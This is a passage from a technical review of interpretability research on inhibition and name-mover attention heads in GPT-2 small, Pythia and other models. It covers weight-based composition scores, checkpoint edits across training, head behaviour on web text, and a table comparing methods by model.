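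Most of the signals that ACC++ selected in Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B use one direction of the reading head's QK matrix, as in GPT-2 small. This result covers all the attention heads in the traces, and the researchers don't report separately on connections from inhibition heads to mover heads.

### Weight searches since 2024

No published study appears to have repeated the component search on a rotary model by scoring each component of an inhibition head against a mover head's query. The closest method is the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues, which compares whole heads. For queries it uses Q without K, and a rotation inside the head doesn't change the set of directions that Q reads.

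As in GPT-2 small, the kernel outperformed the whole-head composition score in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses rotary embeddings, and BLOOM-560M, which doesn't. On the ranking test used for GPT-2 small, the kernel scored 0.247 for query composition in Qwen2 and 0.358 in BLOOM, compared with 0.140 and 0.151 for the whole-head score. Both kernel scores are lower than the 0.446 in GPT-2 small, but the drop may not mean much because the share of labelled heads can differ between models.

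Two other papers from 2026 use the weights of rotary models to study individual heads. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives one number per head that measures how strongly the head can respond to rotary positions. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this number and induction behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) rebuilds attention scores from parts that depend on relative position, and uses them to recognise previous-token heads. Either method could help find candidate heads in a larger model, but neither identifies which heads exchange signals.

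### The component over the course of training

Merullo and colleagues used Pythia-160m's training checkpoints to trace component 6.6.2 back from the finished model. They used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in the position of the name to avoid. In the finished model, the activations along this component form two clusters, one for each position, and everything else lies near zero. They measured separability, the extent to which the two prompts in a pair fall into opposite clusters. They projected the activations of earlier checkpoints onto the final model's 6.6.2 and plotted the result over training, but they don't say at which step the separation appears.

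They also edited the checkpoints. Adding the final 6.6.2 matrix to head 6.6 strengthened the inhibition of the mover head at earlier checkpoints, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition. They call this model editing at training time, but they describe only changes to saved checkpoints and don't mention any further training afterward.

The addition is the more informative edit because the added matrix only helps if the rest of the circuit can already use it. Head 6.6 has to attend to the repeated name, the stream there has to contain the position signal along the direction that 6.6.2 reads, and the mover head has to respond to what 6.6.2 writes. If the edit works at a checkpoint where the model's own inhibition is weak, the missing part was probably in head 6.6 itself. Such a result also suggests that the directions other heads use stay fairly constant during training.

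Subtraction is harder to interpret because it can reverse the component instead of removing it. If the component has reached 30% of its final strength, subtracting the final version leaves −70%, which steers the mover away from the position it should attend to. The inhibition score should then fall even if the model hardly used the component before the edit.

Tigges and colleagues found that heads with name-mover behaviour emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training across the Pythia models, during or just before the models learn the IOI task. That is roughly steps 950 to 3,800, at 2.1 million tokens per step. Merullo and colleagues used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so only three, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, fall in this period. Pythia's more closely spaced checkpoints end at step 512. The available checkpoints can therefore show that the channel exists at some stage, but they can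 hardly show whether the inhibition component or the mover head came first.

Individual heads also change roles during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 behaved like a name mover from about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. Head 6.6 could not have influenced it, because 4.6 is in an earlier layer. An early checkpoint with low separability along 6.6.2 might therefore lack an inhibition signal, or the signal might come from another head or lie along another direction. Repeating the search for inhibition heads and components at each checkpoint would distinguish these cases.

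The mechanism is much steadier at the level of groups of heads. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of the earlier heads' total effect on the movers comes from the inhibition heads. They measured this share at every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints for larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters. It was generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically. One requirement for counting a head as an inhibition head was that removing its position information while keeping the name lowered the movers' attention to the correct name. This is good evidence that a position signal from inhibition heads exists in models more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small. Because the patches replaced whole head outputs, the results don't show how many directions the signal takes up.

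### Inhibition heads on web text

IOI and list prompts are artificial, so Merullo and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText documents to see where the four inhibition heads attend strongly. The heads are active mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. At a comma, or at the "and" in "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already mentioned. The researchers argue that the heads do the same job in ordinary text as on the test prompts, keeping the model from naming an item twice.

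The examples fit that reading, but the researchers selected them for high attention. They therefore show what the heads can respond to, but not what fraction of a head's strong attention falls on lists or how often the heads stay inactive at a list separator. The researchers also thought that heads 6.1, 6.7 and 8.3, which are not inhibition heads, looked similar, though less focused on list items.

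Attention also shows only which tokens a head reads from. The web-text examples don't establish that component 8.6.2 dominates what 8.6 writes there, or that mover heads avoid the listed items as a result. Franco and colleagues found code and formulas behind the "second item" signal from 8.6 to 9.9. These are ordered, as lists are, but many contain nothing that the model should avoid repeating. A direct test would take list items from a random sample of web text, delete the inhibition components, and count how often the model then predicts an item that the list already contains.

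### Which models, by which method

Pythia-160m is the largest model in which anyone has reported isolating a single component of an inhibition head. For larger models, the evidence concerns whole heads, attention signals in general, or accuracy alone.

| Method | Models | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Component scores, deletions and subspace patches (Merullo and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | Single components |
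| Path patching and checkpoint edits (Merullo and colleagues) | Pythia-160m | One head and its main component |
| Forced attention on the coloured-objects task | GPT-2 medium | Whole heads |
| Projection kernel (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, BLOOM-560M, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Whole heads, from weights |
| Path patching over training (Tigges and colleagues) | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Groups of heads |
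| ACC++ tracing (Franco and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m, mGPT, Gemma-2 2B | Directions read by any attention head |
| Accuracy on lists (Merullo and colleagues) | OPT and Pythia, up to 6.9 billion | Behaviour only |
| IOI performance over training (Tigges and colleagues) | Pythia, up to 12 billion | Behaviour only |

The Pythia models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters are the obvious ones to test next, because path patching has already located their inhibition heads. Deleting one component at a time, which is most likely the test that singled out 6.6.2, requires only the OV matrix, so it would work in these models without a solution to the rotary problem.
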